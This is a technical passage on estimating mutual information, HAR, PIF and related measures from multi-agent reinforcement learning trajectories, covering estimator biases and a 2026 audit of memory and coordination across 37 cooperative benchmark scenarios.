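
- **Training:** The IPPO settings were nearly identical. Both papers list ten billion training steps, separate networks for each agent, and the same learning rate and entropy bonus. The 2025 paper used eight random seeds and the 2026 paper ten.
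- **Combining agents:** The 2025 paper averages over agents, whereas the 2026 paper takes the highest value in each run. This should also raise the score.
- **Estimation:** Both papers estimate information from nearby data points, but the details may differ. The documentation for the 2026 software warns that its estimates can shrink towards zero when there are many actions and the observations contain many numbers, as in Hanabi.

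Estimation therefore seems the most likely explanation, and the 2026 values look too low. For a feed-forward policy, any uncertainty about the action that remains once we know the observation is noise. A normalised OAR of 0.11 would mean that 89% of the feed-forward IPPO team's action entropy was noise. Such a team should play badly unless many of its choices made no difference, yet Forkel and colleagues cite earlier work in which IPPO and MAPPO achieved high returns in Hanabi. The 2025 figure is also doubtful because it is hard to reconcile with the same paper's much lower figure for the hidden state.

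## How are these quantities estimated from recorded trajectories?

The worked examples so far used known probabilities. A researcher with a trained team usually has only recordings and must estimate information from a limited number of steps. The choice of method can change the estimate a great deal, as the two Hanabi scores suggest.

### Counting

If observations and actions take only a few values, we can count how often each combination occurs and put the frequencies into the formula. Statisticians call this the plug-in estimate. It is accurate with enough data, but otherwise it tends to be too high.

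Suppose a lamp and a button are each on or off with equal probability, independently of each other, and we record two episodes. A quarter of the time, both the lamp and the button differ between the episodes, so the lamp seems to predict the button perfectly and the estimate is 1 bit. Otherwise the estimate is 0. The average estimate is therefore 0.25 bits, although the true value is 0. The overestimates don't average out because the estimate can't be negative.

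If $X$ and $Y$ are independent given $Z$, and every combination is reasonably common, the plug-in estimate of $I(X;Y \mid Z)$ is too high by about

$$\frac{|Z|\,(|X|-1)\,(|Y|-1)}{2N} \text{ nats}$$

where $N$ is the number of recorded steps and $|X|$ is the number of values $X$ can take. Suppose an agent has four possible actions and four possible observations, and we estimate HAR using a window of three past observations. There are 64 possible histories, so 8,000 steps give an error of about 0.07 bits. With ten possible observations there are 1,000 histories, and the formula gives 2.7 bits, which is more than the entropy of a four-way choice. The approximation has broken down because there are now more combinations of history and observation than recorded steps. In the extreme case, every history occurs only once and seems to determine the action that followed it. An agent that acts purely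 at random would then have a normalised HAR of 1.

One can subtract the expected error, but Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger warn in *Estimating Mutual Information* that the first correction is often not enough. The error may also have affected Reid and colleagues' robot arm study, which had 1,000 states and 343 actions. If the arm had visited every state equally often, a policy that ignored its input would have appeared to have more than 1 bit of state–action information after 200,000 steps. Some of the 0.84 bits they measured early in training may therefore be estimation error.

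We have to bin continuous observations before we can count them, and the estimate depends on the bin size. Ross (2014), in *Mutual Information between Discrete and Continuous Data Sets*, tested this on two artificial data sets of 10,000 points each. Estimates were too high with small bins and too low with large ones. The best size was about 100 points per bin for one data set and about 600 for the other, and a researcher could not have worked out which to use from any simple statistic of the data.

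### Distances to neighbours

Kraskov and colleagues' method avoids bins by using the distances between data points. It was designed for two continuous variables and works as follows:

1. For each recorded point $i$, find its $k$-th nearest neighbour. The distance between two points is the difference in $X$ or the difference in $Y$, whichever is larger.
2. Count the points that are closer to $i$ than this distance in $X$, whatever their value of $Y$. Call this number $n_x(i)$, and find $n_y(i)$ in the same way.
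3. Calculate

$$\hat{I}(X;Y) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\psi(N) + \psi(k) - \psi(n_x(i)+1) - \psi(n_y(i)+1)\right]$$

The digamma function $\psi$ is close to the natural logarithm for large arguments, so the estimate is in nats and each point contributes roughly $\log \frac{kN}{n_x n_y}$.

Suppose there are 8,000 points and $k$ is 5. If 200 points (2.5%) are close to point $i$ in $X$ and 200 are close in $Y$, then under independence we would expect 2.5% of 2.5% of the points, which is 5, to be close in both. This equals $k$, so point $i$ contributes about zero. If only 100 points were close in each, we would expect 1.25 to be close in both. The actual count of 5 is four times that, so the point would contribute about 2 bits.

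The method uses the same distance for all three counts so that their errors mostly cancel. In Kraskov and colleagues' simulations, the estimate for independent variables averaged zero for every distribution they tried, though they couldn't prove that this always holds. Gao, Oh and Viswanath (2016), in *Demystifying Fixed k-Nearest Neighbor Information Estimators*, later proved that the estimate approaches the true value as the amount of data grows.

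A small $k$ keeps the neighbours close but makes the estimate noisy. *Quantifying information transfer and mediation along causal pathways in complex systems* (2015) therefore recommends a small $k$ for measuring how much information there is and a larger $k$ for testing whether there is any. Tessera and colleagues' default of 25 neighbours seems better suited to testing.

Frenzel and Pompe extended the method to conditional mutual information, which HAR and the measures between agents require. Mesner and Shalizi (2019), in *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables*, describe how it works. We find the $k$-th neighbour using $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ together, then count the points within that distance in $X$ and $Z$, in $Y$ and $Z$, and in $Z$ alone:

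$$\hat{I}(X;Y \mid Z) = \psi(k) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\psi(n_{xz}(i)+1) + \psi(n_{yz}(i)+1) - \psi(n_z(i)+1)\right]$$

The count $n_z$ takes the place of $N$, because we now compare each step only with steps where $Z$ was similar.

These formulas assume independent samples, but consecutive steps of an episode are often nearly identical. *Meteorology-driven Causal Nowcasting of Fugitive Landfill Emissions from Measured Coupling Timescales*, a 2026 study of gas emissions, deals with this by not counting points as neighbours if they are close together in time. Randomly sampling steps from a long recording also helps.

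Exact repeats also cause problems, because two steps with the same observation and action are at distance zero, which the formulas for continuous variables don't allow for. Repeats are common in games like Overcooked, where cooks stand on a grid and choose from a short list of actions. *Quantifying the informativity of emission lines to infer physical conditions* (2024) warns that duplicates can seriously bias the estimate unless one handles them properly, for example by adding a little noise. Mesner and Shalizi instead changed the formula to count all tied neighbours.

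### Discrete actions

Ross's method is for one discrete and one continuous variable, such as an action and an observation. For each step, we find the $k$-th nearest observation among the steps where the agent took the same action. We then count how many steps of any kind are at least that close:

$$\hat{I}(O;A) = \psi(k) + \psi(N) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\psi(N_{a_i}) + \psi(m_i)\right]$$

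Here $N_{a_i}$ is the number of steps with the same action as step $i$, including step $i$, and $m_i$ is the number of close steps, excluding step $i$.

For example, suppose an agent presses a button in a quarter of all steps. For one of these steps, the third-nearest press is the sixth-nearest step overall. Half of the six nearest steps are therefore presses, which is twice the overall share, so this step contributes roughly 1 bit.

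*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) uses Ross's method to study test questions for AI models. It suggests that the best $k$ for this method will usually be smaller than for Kraskov and colleagues' method. In Ross's method, $k$ counts only the neighbours that share a discrete value, so the same $k$ covers a wider area.

Another approach is to estimate the action probabilities themselves. For each recorded step, we find the $k$ steps with the most similar inputs and count how often the agent took each action. In its usual form, with $n_a$ as the number of neighbours where the agent took action $a$ and $m$ as the number of possible actions, the estimate is

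$$\hat{p}(a \mid \text{input}) = \frac{n_a + \alpha}{k + \alpha m}$$

The smoothing constant $\alpha$ keeps the estimated probabilities above zero. For HAR, we estimate the probabilities twice, once from neighbours with a similar observation and history, and once from neighbours with a similar observation alone. The HAR estimate is the average divergence between the two sets of probabilities.

Like counting, this method gives a positive estimate even when the true information is zero. If an agent chooses between two actions at random, two separate groups of 25 neighbours will rarely contain the same number of each action. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the difference in counts alone produces an estimate of roughly 0.05 bits.

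Smoothing also has the opposite effect of hiding real information. Suppose an agent's action depends entirely on its input, and all 25 neighbours of a step show the same action. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the estimates are as follows:

| Possible actions | Estimated probability of the action | Apparent uncertainty | Largest possible entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.14 bits | 1 bit |
| 10 | 0.85 | 1.09 bits | 3.32 bits |
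| 20 | 0.73 | 2.00 bits | 4.32 bits |
| 100 | 0.34 | 5.30 bits | 6.64 bits |

The true uncertainty is zero in every row. Two-player Hanabi has about 20 possible moves, so even a deterministic player that used all of them equally often would get a normalised OAR of only about 0.54. Smoothing could therefore explain part of the low Hanabi scores of 2026, but not a fall to 0.11.

Tessera and colleagues warn in their documentation that too much smoothing can make every measure exactly zero, which can happen when the action labels have gaps. Suppose an agent uses only two actions, labelled 0 and 99, and the software allows for 100 actions. The actions have at most 1 bit of entropy, but their entropy given the input, calculated from the smoothed probabilities, is 5.30 bits. The difference is negative, so software that doesn't allow negative information would report zero. Tessera and colleagues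 recommend checking the labels, reducing $\alpha$ (to 0.01, for example), or using more neighbours or samples. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the estimated probability in the last row of the table would rise from 0.34 to 0.96.

### From recordings to published scores

Tessera and colleagues' software, *dec-pomdp-diagnostics*, puts these methods together. By default, it does the following for each trained team:

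1. It takes at most 8,000 steps per agent, choosing the same steps for every agent so that their records still match.
2. It represents the history by the hidden state, or by a three-step window for a feed-forward policy.
3. It estimates each measure from neighbours. It uses Frenzel and Pompe's method for continuous actions and estimated action probabilities for discrete ones, with 25 neighbours and a smoothing constant of 0.5. It uses Ross's method for OAR when the observations contain few numbers.
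4. It divides by the relevant entropy.
5. It shuffles the actions, repeats the calculation five times, and averages the five results.
6. It reports a dependence if the original score is at least 0.01 above this average.

The average of the shuffled scores is the permutation null, an estimate of what the method reports when nothing depends on anything. In their 2026 paper, Tessera and colleagues shuffle each agent's actions separately within each episode and leave the observations in place. An agent that went left, left, right and then waited might now go right, left, wait and left. It still goes left twice, but its actions no longer match what it saw, what it remembered or what its teammates did. (Shuffling also breaks the link between an agent's actions and its current observations. If the original HAR is too high because the method has missed part of that link, the shuffled scores won't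 reveal the error.)

An example in the documentation shows why some comparison is necessary. Two agents choose between two actions at random for 1,200 steps, and their observations are random numbers. All the true values are zero, but the software gives these normalised scores:

| | Original | Average after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| HAR | 0.0430 | 0.0442 |
| PIF | 0.0377 | 0.0355 |
| AA | 0.0278 | 0.0278 |
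| DAI | 0.0365 | 0.0360 |

The software correctly reports no dependence, because no score exceeds its shuffled average by 0.01. The rule in the 2026 paper counts any score above the shuffled average as meaningful, so PIF and DAI would both have passed it here.

### Many dimensions

Neighbour methods assume that the agent behaves in much the same way at neighbouring points. This assumption becomes doubtful when the inputs contain many numbers, because the nearest neighbours may be far away. With 8,000 steps, 25 neighbours are about 0.3% of the data. If the inputs were spread evenly over their range, a box containing 0.3% of them would cover 0.3% of each number's range in one dimension, 56% in ten dimensions, and 96% in 128 dimensions.

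Most of the recurrent networks in the 2026 paper have hidden states of 128 numbers, and PIF uses the hidden states and observations of two agents. Real hidden states don't spread out evenly, so the problem is less severe than these percentages suggest, but more data is unlikely to solve it in practice. Mesner and Shalizi cite a bound on the error of Kraskov and colleagues' method that shrinks roughly in proportion to $N^{-1/d}$, where $N$ is the number of samples and $d$ is the total number of dimensions. If the error itself shrank that slowly, halving it in 20 dimensions would take about a million times as much data.

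When neighbours are too far away, their actions reflect the agent's general behaviour rather than its response to a particular situation, so the estimated information shrinks. Mesner and Shalizi prove that their estimate tends to zero as the number of dimensions in $Z$ grows, and they expect the same of similar methods.

Estimates of HAR can also be too high. Suppose an observation contains 50 numbers, of which the agent uses only one. Steps with similar observations may differ in that number, so the observation seems to predict the action poorly. But training may have made the network's hidden state depend mostly on that number, so steps with similar hidden states will have similar actions. The hidden state then seems to add information, even if it encodes only the current observation.

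### Strong dependence

Neighbour methods also have trouble when variables are very strongly related. *Efficient Estimation of Mutual Information for Strongly Dependent Variables* (Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan, 2014) proves that the number of samples these methods need grows exponentially with the true mutual information. For two scalar variables, each extra bit of mutual information roughly doubles the number of samples needed.

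The counts $n_x$ and $n_y$ can't be much smaller than $k$, because any point that is close in both variables is also close in each one. An estimate therefore can't be much larger than $\log_2(N/k)$. With 8,000 steps and 25 neighbours, this limit is 8.3 bits. If a robot's movement follows its observation with an error of one thousandth of its range, the true value is about 10 bits, so the estimate would be too low for any set of 8,000 steps.

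In such cases, the data points lie along a thin line, but the method treats the whole square around each point as evenly filled. Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan replaced the square with a narrow rectangle aligned with the line. In tests with 5,000 samples, their estimates kept rising as they reduced the noise, while estimates from Kraskov and colleagues' method levelled off.

This limit matters for the continuous actions in MaBrax, but hardly at all for a choice among ten actions, where the information can't exceed 3.32 bits. In most of the test environments, the number of dimensions is a more serious problem.

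### Neural estimators

Neural networks can often find the relevant parts of a large input, which makes them an obvious alternative. Mutual information neural estimation (MINE) trains a network $f$ to make the right-hand side of this inequality as large as possible, in nats:

$$I(X;Y) \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{paired}}[f(x,y)] - \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\!\left[e^{f(x,y)}\right]$$

The first average uses the recorded pairs, and the second pairs each $x$ with a randomly chosen $y$. The network learns to give high values to pairs that are more common in the recorded data than in the random pairings. DINE applies the same idea to directed information, using recurrent networks to process the sequences. TREET applies it to transfer entropy, using transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

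The inequality holds for the true averages, but a researcher has to estimate them from a sample. A few rare combinations with a very high $f$ can dominate the second average, and if the sample misses them, the estimate can be far too high. A network can also memorise its training data, so the final estimate should come from separate recordings.

McAllester and Stratos, in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that a lower bound on mutual information that holds with high confidence for any distribution can't grow faster than the logarithm of the number of samples. To see why in a simplified form, suppose we draw a list of a billion pairs from the real distribution, then generate data by picking pairs from the list at random. A set of 8,000 picks would probably contain no repeats, so nobody could tell it from real data. But each pick has an entropy of only about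 30 bits, so the mutual information between the two halves of a pair can't exceed 30 bits. A method that has to be right in both cases therefore can't guarantee more than about 30 bits from 8,000 samples.

For discrete actions, 30 bits is far more than anyone needs, but the same argument has a much more serious consequence for HAR. If no two observations on the list are the same, the observation identifies the entry and therefore the action, so history adds nothing and HAR is zero. This means that recordings in which observations never repeat can't guarantee that HAR is above zero, however long they are, unless we assume something about the agent. Neighbour methods assume that similar observations lead to similar action probabilities, and neural methods assume that the network can learn the relationship.

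With discrete actions, a simpler way to use a neural network is to train it to predict the action from the observation, then measure its average log loss, $-\log_2 q(a \mid o)$, on new recordings. Here $q$ is the probability the network gave to the action the agent took. On average, this loss can't be lower than $\mathbb{H}(A \mid O)$, so subtracting it from the action entropy gives a lower bound on OAR, apart from sampling error. To estimate HAR, we compare the losses of two networks, one of which also receives the history. Either network may predict worse than it could, so the difference can be too high or too low.

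### Reading the probabilities from the policy

Researchers who study brains or markets have to estimate everything from recordings. With a trained agent, we also have the policy, so we can give the network any recorded input and read off the exact probability of every action.

This means that we don't need to estimate the second entropy in HAR from neighbours:

$$\text{HAR} = \underbrace{\mathbb{H}(A \mid O)}_{\text{to be estimated}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{H}(A \mid O,H)}_{\text{from the network}}$$

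At each recorded step, we calculate the entropy of the network's action probabilities, then average over all steps. The only error comes from the limited sample of situations. The number of dimensions doesn't matter, because we never compare one situation with another. The probabilities must be the ones the agent used, so if a filter removes illegal moves, we have to apply it before calculating the entropy.

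To find $\mathbb{H}(A \mid O)$, we average the network's action probabilities over all the histories that can accompany an observation. This is easy if observations repeat. In version B of the example, the receiver observes nothing at step 2, so the observation is the same in every episode. Suppose the bit was 1 in 12 of 20 recorded episodes. The network gives action 1 a probability of 0.9 in those 12 and 0.1 in the other eight. The average is 0.58, which has an entropy of 0.981 bits. Subtracting 0.469 bits, the entropy of the network's output in each episode, gives an HAR of 0.512 bits, close to the true value of 0.531 even with so few episodes.

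If observations rarely repeat, we can train a second network, $q$, to predict the agent's action probabilities from the current observation alone. The average divergence between the two networks is then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[D\big(\pi(\cdot \mid O,H)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid O)\big)\right] = \text{HAR} + \mathbb{E}\left[D\big(p(\cdot \mid O)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid O)\big)\right]$$

where $D$ is the divergence and $p(\cdot \mid O)$ is the true average of the agent's probabilities. The last term is the second network's error, and it can't be negative. On new recordings, the result is therefore an upper bound on HAR, apart from sampling error. If it is close to zero, the agent makes little use of its memory beyond what it currently sees. If it is high, either the agent uses its memory or the second network has learned badly.

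We don't need a second network for a feed-forward policy, because its HAR is zero. We can also calculate its OAR almost directly, as the entropy of its average action probabilities minus the average entropy of its action probabilities at each step. This would be a good way to check the 2026 result for Hanabi.

The policies are less help with some of the measures between agents:

| Measure | What the policies provide | What remains |
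|---|---|---|
| PIF | both entropies, which are equal if agent $j$'s record is complete | nothing |
| AA | both agents' action probabilities given their own records | averaging over what the agents might remember, given both current observations |
| DAI | agent $j$'s action probabilities once it has its new observation | averaging over the observations $j$ might receive, given $j$'s past alone and given both agents' pasts |

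Tessera and colleagues' software takes observations, actions and hidden states as input, but not action probabilities, so it has to estimate even the entropies that could be computed exactly from the policies.

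## What did an audit of 37 cooperative tasks find?

In 2026, Tessera and colleagues used these estimates to examine whether agents must overcome the main difficulties of a Dec-POMDP to succeed on popular benchmarks. Agents in a Dec-POMDP may have to infer hidden facts from their history and coordinate with teammates who know different things. If a team can succeed on a benchmark without doing either, a high return on it is weak evidence that an algorithm can handle such problems.

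The audit covered 37 scenarios: three from MPE, twelve from SMAX, sixteen from the two versions of Overcooked, five from MaBrax, and two-player Hanabi. Nine of the SMAX scenarios are remakes of the original SMAC maps, and three follow SMACv2.

The researchers trained teams in each scenario with IPPO and MAPPO, using both feed-forward and recurrent networks. This gave four configurations, each with 10 random seeds. The exception was the original Overcooked, which had only the two IPPO configurations because both cooks see everything and a centralised critic would have no extra information. Every agent had its own network, since sharing weights can cause training problems when agents need different roles. Training lasted ten million steps in MPE and SMAX, 100 million in MaBrax and ten billion in Hanabi.

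### The return gap

To find out whether memory helped, Tessera and colleagues paired each recurrent team with the feed-forward team that had the same scenario, training method and seed. The return gap is the difference between their mean returns $J$ in evaluation:

$$\Delta_{\text{Mem}} = J(\pi_{\text{RNN}}) - J(\pi_{\text{FF}})$$

where RNN stands for the recurrent network and FF for the feed-forward one. They then used a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether the median gap in each scenario was above zero. This test ranks the pairs from the smallest difference to the largest, ignoring which team won, and adds up the ranks of the pairs that the feed-forward team won. If memory made no difference, each pair would be equally likely to go either way, and a very low total would be rare.

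Suppose the recurrent team wins nine of ten pairs and loses the one with the largest difference. The total is 10. Of the 1,024 possible patterns of wins and losses, 43 give a total of 10 or less, so $p$ is 0.042, just under the threshold of 0.05. If the recurrent team won all ten pairs by a tiny margin, $p$ would be 0.001, so a significant gap can be small. Because the test is one-sided, it can't show that memory made a team worse.

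### Four decision rules

Tessera and colleagues turned the measures into four yes-or-no questions about each scenario:

1. Agents benefit from memory if the return gap is significant and the recurrent policy's HAR exceeds its permutation null.
2. Teammate information helps predict actions if PIF exceeds its null.
3. Synchronous coordination emerges if AA exceeds its null.
4. Temporal coordination emerges if DAI exceeds its null.

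The first rule includes the HAR condition because a recurrent team might win for reasons unrelated to memory, such as being easier to train. HAR exceeded its null in all 37 scenarios, so the verdicts on memory depend entirely on the return test.

For the information measures, the researchers took the highest value of any agent in each run, then the highest across the training configurations. A high value for one agent in one configuration is therefore enough to flag a scenario. They call this conservative, which is true when they conclude that a property is absent, but it also makes it easier to conclude that a property is present.

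### Results by suite

The table shows how many scenarios met each condition.

| Suite | Scenarios | Memory improved return | HAR | PIF | AA | DAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SMAX, original maps | 9 | 9 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| SMAX, V2 maps | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| MaBrax | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Hanabi | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Overcooked, original | 5 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
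| Overcooked V2 | 11 | 0 | 11 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| Total | 37 | 16 | 37 | 26 | 24 | 30 |

MPE is the only suite in which every scenario passed all four rules. Adding up the smallest count for each suite shows that at most eight of the 37 scenarios passed all four.

Whether memory helped was almost unrelated to whether PIF exceeded its null. PIF did so in 12 of the 16 scenarios where memory helped and in 14 of the other 21. Tessera and colleagues infer that hidden facts about the environment and hidden information held by teammates are separate sources of difficulty. That is plausible, but the two results would also be nearly unrelated if one of the measures mostly reflected something else.

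AA and DAI also often disagreed. In ten scenarios, DAI exceeded its null but AA did not, and in four the reverse was true. On the three SMAX V2 maps, AA never exceeded its null, while DAI did on two. The researchers attribute this to units taking up positions in sequence rather than acting at the same moment. In the original Overcooked, AA exceeded its null on all five layouts and DAI on only two. The researchers see this as a sign of rigid conventions about where each cook goes, although AA is zero for a convention in which the roles never change.

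The counts also don't show how small many of the values are. Normalised AA was 0.01 or 0.02 in all five original Overcooked layouts, which passed, and 0.01 in Hanabi, which did not pass. Tessera and colleagues say the measures are not strict pass/fail tests and advise caution with borderline cases.

They also stress that the scores describe the policies these algorithms learned, not the tasks, so a stronger or weaker algorithm might produce a different profile on the same scenario. The paper doesn't always keep to this distinction, for example when it describes MPE as the only suite where every scenario "demands" both forms of coordination.

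### Depending on history and benefiting from it

The audit mainly found that agents often depend on their history without benefiting from it. HAR was above its null in every scenario, but memory improved the return in only 43% of them. Tessera and colleagues suggest that many policies track past information that gives them no advantage over using their current observations alone.

This is certainly possible. Suppose a cook can take onions from either of two equally convenient piles, and always goes back to the one it used last time. If the current observation doesn't show which pile that was, the choice adds up to 1 bit of HAR and nothing to the return. (Estimates of HAR can also be too high when observations contain many numbers, and shuffling doesn't correct for this, so 37 out of 37 is weaker evidence of dependence than it looks.)

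The return gaps are stronger evidence because they don't rely on estimates of information. If memory never helped, about two of the 37 tests would still pass by chance, far fewer than the 16 that did. In the original Overcooked, both cooks see everything, so memory shouldn't be necessary. As expected, it produced no significant gain in any of the five layouts.

The results from the other 21 scenarios are harder to interpret. Tessera and colleagues conclude that current observations often suffice for strong performance. But a recurrent network can do anything a comparable feed-forward network can do by ignoring its memory, so if it scores lower, it probably trained less well. The median gap was negative in 14 of the 21 scenarios, including nine of the eleven Overcooked V2 layouts. In one MaBrax scenario, which uses a robot called Ant, recurrent teams scored 1,028 points less than feed-forward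 teams. In such cases, we can't tell whether memory is useless or these networks failed to learn how to use it.

In Hanabi, remembering past hints should help, yet the median gap was 0.279 points and not significant. The researchers attribute this to the algorithms, which they say failed to make meaningful use of recurrent networks. That explanation could apply equally to Overcooked V2.

Hidden information may have mattered in Overcooked V2, where the median return was higher with MAPPO than with IPPO in ten of the eleven layouts, by up to 47 points. This suggests that the critic's extra information made learning easier, but it doesn't show that the agents needed that information when acting. In all 15 MPE and SMAX scenarios, by contrast, giving agents memory raised the median return more than switching from IPPO to MAPPO did.

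### Three tasks in MPE

Tessera and colleagues looked more closely at the three MPE tasks, which differ in what the agents can see and say.

In Simple Reference, two agents move, and each sees the other's goal but not its own. They can send each other messages with ten dimensions. In Speaker–Listener, a speaker that can't move sees the goal, and a listener has to reach it. The listener learns about the goal only through the speaker's messages, which have three dimensions. In Simple Spread, the agents have to cover different landmarks and can't send messages.

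The return gaps were significant in all three tasks. The information scores below are normalised and come from recurrent teams trained with MAPPO.

| Task | Return gap | HAR | DAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Reference | 6.50 | about 0.06 | low |
| Speaker–Listener | 14.84 | about 0.10 | above 0.15 |
| Simple Spread | 2.50 | highest of the three | about 0.12 |

The researchers attribute the low HAR in Simple Reference to agents having little need to remember their goals, which they can get from their partners again at every step. HAR even fell during training. They interpret the high DAI in Speaker–Listener as the speaker's continuing influence on the listener. DAI counts only information the listener couldn't have predicted, so a high value would mean that the listener kept responding to such information in the messages rather than hearing the goal once and remembering it.

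Simple Spread also had the highest PIF. According to Tessera and colleagues, its agents consider one another's private trajectories to avoid heading for the same landmark. But they can do this only through what they observe, which doesn't count towards PIF.

They conclude that bottlenecks in the flow of information shape the kind of coordination agents learn. The results fit this idea, but the tasks also differ in goals, rewards and teams, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the bottlenecks. A cleaner test would keep one task and change only the size of its message channel.

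The case study also illustrates that HAR is only loosely related to the benefit of memory. Simple Spread had the highest HAR and the smallest return gap. The order of the gaps is weak evidence, because returns in different tasks have no common scale. Still, the researchers say that agents in Simple Reference default to reactive behaviour, yet memory significantly improved their return.

One possible reason is that the MPE teams differed in more than memory. In the settings listed in the paper, feed-forward MAPPO ran 128 copies of the environment in parallel, while recurrent MAPPO ran 16. Each round of training used 128 steps from every copy, so over the same ten million steps the feed-forward networks had about 610 rounds and the recurrent networks about 4,880. They also used different activation functions, which determine how strongly each unit responds to its input. The IPPO teams in MPE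 matched in both respects, as did all the SMAX teams, so the twelve SMAX results are better evidence that recurrent networks have an advantage.

### Hidden information in Overcooked and SMAX

PIF exceeded its null in one of the five original Overcooked layouts (20%) and in nine of the eleven Overcooked V2 layouts (82%). Overcooked V2 hides information by design, so Tessera and colleagues regard the increase as outside confirmation that PIF works.

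The two versions didn't have an equal chance of passing, though. The audit used each layout's highest score across configurations, and the V2 layouts had four configurations while the original ones had two. V2's default training settings also had a smaller entropy bonus and networks twice as wide.

Five layouts appear in both versions, so we can compare them directly. These are the normalised PIF values for teams trained with IPPO:

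| Layout | Original, feed-forward | V2, feed-forward | Original, recurrent | V2, recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Coordination Ring | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Counter Circuit | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Cramped Room | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Forced Coordination | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

PIF rose noticeably in Asymmetric Advantages and, for feed-forward teams, in Counter Circuit, but changed little in the other three original layouts. In the six layouts new in V2, it was between 0.07 and 0.11 for feed-forward teams and between 0.02 and 0.11 for recurrent ones. Much of the contrast between the versions therefore comes from the new layouts. The verdicts on the original layouts changed more than their PIF values. Nine layouts passed in V2 and only six are new, so at least three original layouts must have passed, compared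 with one in the original version.

SMAX showed no such contrast. PIF exceeded its null in six of the nine original maps and two of the three V2 maps, or 67% in both cases. SMACv2 was designed to make partial observability matter more, by creating situations where one agent sees something another needs to know. Tessera and colleagues suggest that several of the original maps already had this property, and that the redesign may not have increased it as intended. The evidence for this is thin, because with only three V2 maps, a different result on one would have changed the V2 share to 33% or 100%.

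### Other tests of whether a task needs memory

Memory significantly improved the return on all nine SMAX remakes of SMAC maps in the audit. This may seem to conflict with the finding that motivated SMACv2, that agents could do well on many of the original maps knowing little more than the time step.

Both findings can be true, because a recurrent agent can count steps and so follow a timetable, while a feed-forward agent can't unless its observation includes the time. Some of the return gap in SMAX may therefore come from counting rather than from remembering what the agent saw. One could test this by giving feed-forward agents the time step as an input and measuring how much of the gap remains.

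In their 2025 paper, Tessera and colleagues had found that feed-forward teams did about as well as recurrent teams in Hanabi and better in MaBrax. They argued that a robot's current joint angles and velocities largely determine the best movement, so memory adds little. Even blind agents, which received neither observations nor the time, achieved non-trivial returns on several MaBrax robots. The audit similarly found a significant benefit from memory on only one of the five MaBrax robots.

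Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025) take a different approach in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, a study of mostly single-agent tasks. They call a task "memory improvable" if agents that receive more information about the state do better than agents that receive less, with everything else about equal. An agent that receives less information could hope to close this performance gap by using its memory.

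One example is Battleship, in which a player fires at squares on a grid to find hidden ships. In the hardest version, the agent sees only whether its last shot hit. In the "perfect memory" version, it sees a grid with all its earlier hits and misses. With full observability, it also sees the ships. An agent with a good memory should be able to play the hardest version as well as an agent with the perfect-memory grid, but usually not as well as one that sees the ships.

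This method can reveal when a recurrent network does better for some reason other than making up for missing information. Tao and colleagues trained simulated robots with either their positions or their velocities hidden. In most of these tasks, recurrent agents with the incomplete observations did better than memoryless agents that saw the full state. The memoryless agents weren't missing any information, so the recurrent networks must have had some other advantage. The number of parallel environments and the width of the networks also had large effects in some tasks, which is a reason to be careful when interpreting the MPE gaps.

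The audit compared only recurrent and feed-forward teams. Adding a third team, a feed-forward one with extra information, would help to separate four cases:

| Does extra information help a feed-forward team? | Does memory help? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The missing information matters, and memory recovers some of it |
| Yes | No | The missing information matters, but the history doesn't contain it or the network hasn't learned to use it |
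| No | Yes | The recurrent network has some other advantage |
| No | No | The current observation is enough for these networks |

Without the third team, the audit can't distinguish the first case from the third, or the second from the fourth. In Hanabi, the extra information given to the third team should be a record of all past hints and plays rather than its own cards, because even players with perfect memory can't always work out which cards they hold.

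## When does predictive information fail to show influence?

Even if we knew every probability exactly, transfer entropy and related measures would not be enough to determine what influences an action and by how much. A variable that helps us predict an action may have no effect on it. And if several agents jointly determine an action, we may not be able to say how much of it to credit to each of them.

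### Two exclusive-or examples

In *Information Flows?*, James, Barnett and Crutchfield illustrate the problem of credit with the exclusive-or function, written $\oplus$, which is 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match. If we treat their time series as agents, agent $X$ picks 0 or 1 at random at every step. Agent $Y$ starts at random and then follows the rule

$$Y_t = X_{t-1} \oplus Y_{t-1}$$

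In other words, $Y$ repeats its last action if $X$ played 0 and switches if $X$ played 1.

| Source of information about $Y$'s next action | Bits |
|---|---|
| $X$'s past alone | 0 |
| $Y$'s past alone | 0 |
| $X$'s past, given $Y$'s past | 1 |
| $Y$'s past, given $X$'s past | 1 |
| Both pasts together | 1 |

The transfer entropy from $X$ to $Y$ is 1 bit per step, but James, Barnett and Crutchfield conclude that this bit can't be attributed to either variable's past alone. It seems to come from $X$ because transfer entropy accounts for $Y$'s past first; if we account for $X$'s past first, the whole bit seems to come from $Y$'s own past. They reserve "information flow" for information attributable solely to $X$'s past, and by that definition transfer entropy overestimates the flow.

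$X$ does influence $Y$ here, since changing $X$'s last action would always change $Y$'s next one. The example is therefore a good objection to reading transfer entropy as the amount of information $X$ sends to $Y$, but it doesn't show that a positive value wrongly indicates influence.

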